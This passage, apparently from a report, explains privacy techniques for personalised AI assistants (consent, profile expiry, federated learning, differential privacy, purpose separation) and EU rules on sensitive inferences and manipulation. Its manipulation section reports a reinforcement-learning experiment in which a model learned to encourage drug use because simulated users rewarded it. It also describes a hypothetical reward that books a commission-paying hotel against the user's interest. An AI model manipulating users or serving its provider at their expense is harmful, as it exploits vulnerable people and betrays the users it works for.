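| Differential privacy | Others learning much from one person's data | Patterns learned from everyone else | Small for shared models, severe for personal ones |
| Separate purposes | Use of an attribute for advertising | What others infer from the assistant's behaviour | None for the answers |

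### Before the inference

An assistant should get permission before it makes an inference about a user, and the permission should cover a whole category, such as health. If it infers from three travel questions that a user probably has diabetes, and only then asks to take this into account, the request comes too late. Asking every user at the start also means that the question doesn't reveal an inference about any particular user.

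A ban on a category of information is hard to enforce. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT stored health information about some users despite training meant to prevent this. Deleting "diabetes" from a profile also leaves the clues that suggested it, so the system can infer it again. An assistant could avoid this by never combining requests from different tasks, but a user who needs a fridge when travelling would then have to ask for one on every trip.

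An assistant can often ask what a user needs without asking why. When booking a hotel, it can ask "Do you want a fridge in your room?" The answer gives it all the information the booking requires, so it doesn't have to guess whether the user has diabetes, which it may get wrong. A penalty for disclosure risk, like the one in Active Preference Acquisition, discourages questions that ask for more than the task requires. Asking only about the need doesn't work when the need can't be separated from the reason, as when someone wants to know how to time insulin doses on a long flight.

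### Readable profiles and expiry

Monteiro and colleagues note that current assistants let users read and delete the memories stored about them. Automatic checks on new attributes can remove many errors before the user sees them. But a profile shows only what the system has written down as text. Ana could delete "likes long answers" and still get long answers, because a user vector holds the same preference in a form she cannot read. The system might also reread her old conversations and add the attribute again.

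To prevent that, the profile has to record that she rejected the attribute. If the attribute is sensitive, a note such as "do not infer diabetes" still contains the word she wanted to remove. A note that blocks all health inferences reveals less, but also blocks the useful ones.

Expiry is meant for attributes that were once correct but no longer are. The general user model's decay score makes old statements less likely to come up in a search but doesn't delete them. A system that does delete statements needs different time limits for different attributes. A single limit of 90 days would remove a nut allergy, which the assistant should remember, and could keep a pregnancy on file for weeks after a miscarriage. Asking the user to confirm an attribute before it expires works well for a seat preference, but for a pregnancy it is kinder to let the record lapse without asking.

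### Keeping comparisons on the device

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the updated weights to a server, which averages them and sends the result back. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies federated learning to VPL, which represents each user as a vector.

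The user's comparisons never leave the device. After each round of training, the device sends its updated weights, the number of comparisons it holds, and the mean and variance of the user vector. The mean and variance contain 32 numbers each, or 256 bytes in total. The server groups users by their vectors and sends these vectors to the devices that take part in the next round.

The vectors help prevent posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives every user nearly the same vector. Collapse is more likely here because each device has few comparisons, often all of one kind. VPL's training penalty normally pulls every user's distribution towards the same standard prior. In the federated version, it pulls each user's distribution towards a weighted mixture of other users' distributions, and the device learns the weights. A further penalty pulls each vector towards the centre of its group and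 keeps the centres of different groups apart.

The provider therefore doesn't see what Ana wrote or which answers she picked, but it receives a compressed description of her preferences. The published algorithm adds no noise to the vector's mean before sending it, and the updated weights may also contain some information about her comparisons.

Koo and colleagues report how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, but not how accurately the method predicts choices. They simulated users by dividing an existing set of human comparisons so that half the devices held only judgements of helpfulness and the other half only judgements of harmlessness. These results are for a 2-billion-parameter model and 100 devices.

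| Federated method | Win rate for helpfulness | Win rate for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward (FedBiscuit) | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| VPL with a standard prior | 53.3% | 80.4% |
| Full method | 60.2% | 92.5% |

In a separate test with 20 devices, the full method did almost as well for users it had not trained on (63.2% and 91.2%) as for users it had trained on (65.3% and 94.3%). Each evaluation used at most 30 responses, so a single win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. However, the paper reports variations of only 1 to 3 points.

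Both of the method's main additions require the server to hold users' vectors, so at least part of the improvement over ordinary VPL came from sharing more about each user. The experiment cannot show how much personalisation worsens when comparisons stay on the device, because every method tested was federated. A fair test would include a model trained on the same comparisons collected centrally.

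### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a number on how much a result can reveal about one record in a dataset. A procedure with some randomness in it is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set of results S:

P(result in S, given the first dataset) ≤ exp(ε) × P(result in S, given the second dataset)

Seeing the result can then change someone's odds on any claim about that record by a factor of at most exp(ε). The designer has to decide what counts as a record, which could be one comparison or a person's entire history. The same ε gives a much stronger guarantee if the record is the entire history.

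Suppose Ana's device reports each of her choices truthfully with probability 0.75 and reports the opposite otherwise. The report "long" is three times as likely if she picked the long answer as if she picked the short one, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the two choices were equally likely beforehand, this report raises the probability that she picked the long answer from 50% to 75%.

The ε values of separate reports add up. Twenty comparisons give a total of about 22, a very weak guarantee that allows the odds to change by a factor of up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If Ana always picks the long answer, about 15 of the 20 reports will show that choice, and the server can almost always identify her preference from the majority.

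The device could keep the total at 1.1 by making each report much noisier. It could also work out Ana's general taste from all 20 comparisons and send a single noisy report of that.

| What the device sends | Total ε | How often the server identifies Ana's taste |
|---|---|---|
| 20 choices, each truthful 75% of the time | 22 | 99% |
| 20 choices, each truthful 51.4% of the time | 1.1 | 55% |
| One summary, truthful 75% of the time | 1.1 | 75% |

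The summary is the best of these methods for a total of 1.1. If the server initially considers both tastes equally likely, no method with that guarantee can identify the user's taste correctly more than 75% of the time.

### Protection from whom?

Noise distorts statistics about many people far less. Suppose a company wants to publish how many of its 10,000 users prefer long answers. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the company can achieve an ε of 1.1 by adding random noise with an average size of about 0.9. A true count of 3,000 might come out as 2,999 or 3,001. The share is still about 30%, and the company can use it as a prior for new users.

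A shared reward model, or the shared components of a weighted sum, can benefit similarly from having many users, although training them needs more noise than a single count does. Ana's device could download the components, fit her weights to her exact choices, and score answers without sending the weights anywhere. This protects her from other users and the provider, and she still gets the answers she likes. It works only if the device can also run the language model or choose among answers by itself. If the provider's server tailors answers to her, it needs some information about what she wants.

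An assistant cannot personalise its answers to a user's history while protecting that whole history with differential privacy at a small ε. Such protection requires any given answer to be almost equally likely whichever history the assistant has, but personalisation means giving Ana and Ben different answers because their histories differ.

Even a strong guarantee leaves many inferences possible. Differential privacy limits what others learn from including Ana's data, but the link between fridges, fruit juice and diabetes comes from thousands of other people. A model trained without her data could still apply that link to her next three questions. Monteiro and colleagues note that neither differential privacy nor removing identifying details can fully address the risks of inference. Outsiders may also recover parts of a user model from an assistant's behaviour, wherever the user model is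 stored.

### Separating purposes

A system can store each attribute with a list of permitted uses. "Wants a fridge in hotel rooms" might be available only for booking hotels, so a program that selects advertisements would not find it when searching the profile. This restriction does not reduce the quality of the answers the user gets, and it addresses the discomfort with advertisers that Monteiro and colleagues found.

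The separation has to cover conversations as well as stored attributes. According to Monteiro and colleagues, OpenAI has introduced advertisements personalised to the context of a conversation. Such an advertisement can be based on a question about carbohydrate even if the profile is completely sealed off. Advertisers can also learn about users without receiving any data. If a company pays to reach people who probably have diabetes, anyone who clicks through to its website reveals that they were in that group.

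The reward function needs the same separation. Suppose one hotel is worth 0.9 to the user and another 0.8, but the second pays the provider a commission worth 0.2. If the reward adds the commission to the user's value, the second hotel scores 1.0 and the system books it. The system has then used its information about the user for the provider's benefit, even though no personal data has gone to an advertiser.

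### EU law on sensitive inferences

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Article 9 forbids organisations from processing such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20, the Court of Justice of the EU considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required certain people to declare their interests, including information about a spouse or partner. An authority published the declarations online, and readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name. The Court decided that Article 9 covers data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information", as Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*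 explains. According to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, an organisation that processes such data needs both a legal basis under Article 6, which governs all personal data, and an exception under Article 9.

An assistant's note that a user probably has diabetes would therefore very likely count as health data. The three travel questions might count too, because together they indicate the diagnosis. In *Lindenapotheke*, a later ruling listed in Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*, the Court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, although it was only probable that the customers would take the medicines themselves. It is much less clear whether a request for a fridge would count, because on its own it is weak evidence of diabetes.

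These rules may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. As of early December 2026, the GDPR amendments are not law. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, and every line could change before the two sides agree, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

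The Council's version would state that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI systems on the basis of their "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Many providers already rely on this basis for training, but its legality is disputed. Because the text covers operating AI as well as developing it, a provider could cite it when an assistant builds a user model from ordinary conversations. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that users would keep a right to object. The privacy campaigners at noyb reply in *AI* (2026) that this right would apply anyway, so mentioning it adds no protection.

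The Council of the EU rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data and added safeguards for using sensitive data in AI training, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Commission had also proposed a new exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that ends up in training sets, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*. The EU's data protection authorities, which described the exception as covering "incidental or residual" data, asked in February 2026 for a clearer definition of its scope, according to the presentation *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Such an exception would not obviously help an assistant that deliberately infers an illness to personalise its answers. In comments to the Council, Latvia objected to making an exception for one technology at all, because the GDPR is supposed to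 treat all technologies alike.

### The ban on manipulation

The AI Act, a separate EU law, restricts what a system may do with its knowledge of a user. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. Those two bans have applied since February 2025, and authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that the Parliament approved amendments to the Act in June. They came into force in July, postponing some of the Act's deadlines and adding the ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. That ban takes effect in December 2026.

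The ban on manipulation applies only when several conditions are all met, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

A provider can breach the ban without intending to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Reinforcement learning can produce such unintended manipulation. In the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues, nobody told the model to encourage drug use, but it learned to because some simulated users rewarded it. The Commission's guidelines, as described by the law firm Wiggin, give a similar example of chatbots that supposedly offer mental health support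 but exploit vulnerable users.

Milder influence will often be legal. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the guidelines limit the bans to practices likely to cause serious harm and describe personalised advertising as "not inherently manipulative". A news app that gradually made people prefer outrage would be hard to judge, because the change might take months, no single story would do serious harm, and by the end most users would say they liked the app. A regulator would also need data on individual users, because averages can hide severe harm to a small minority.
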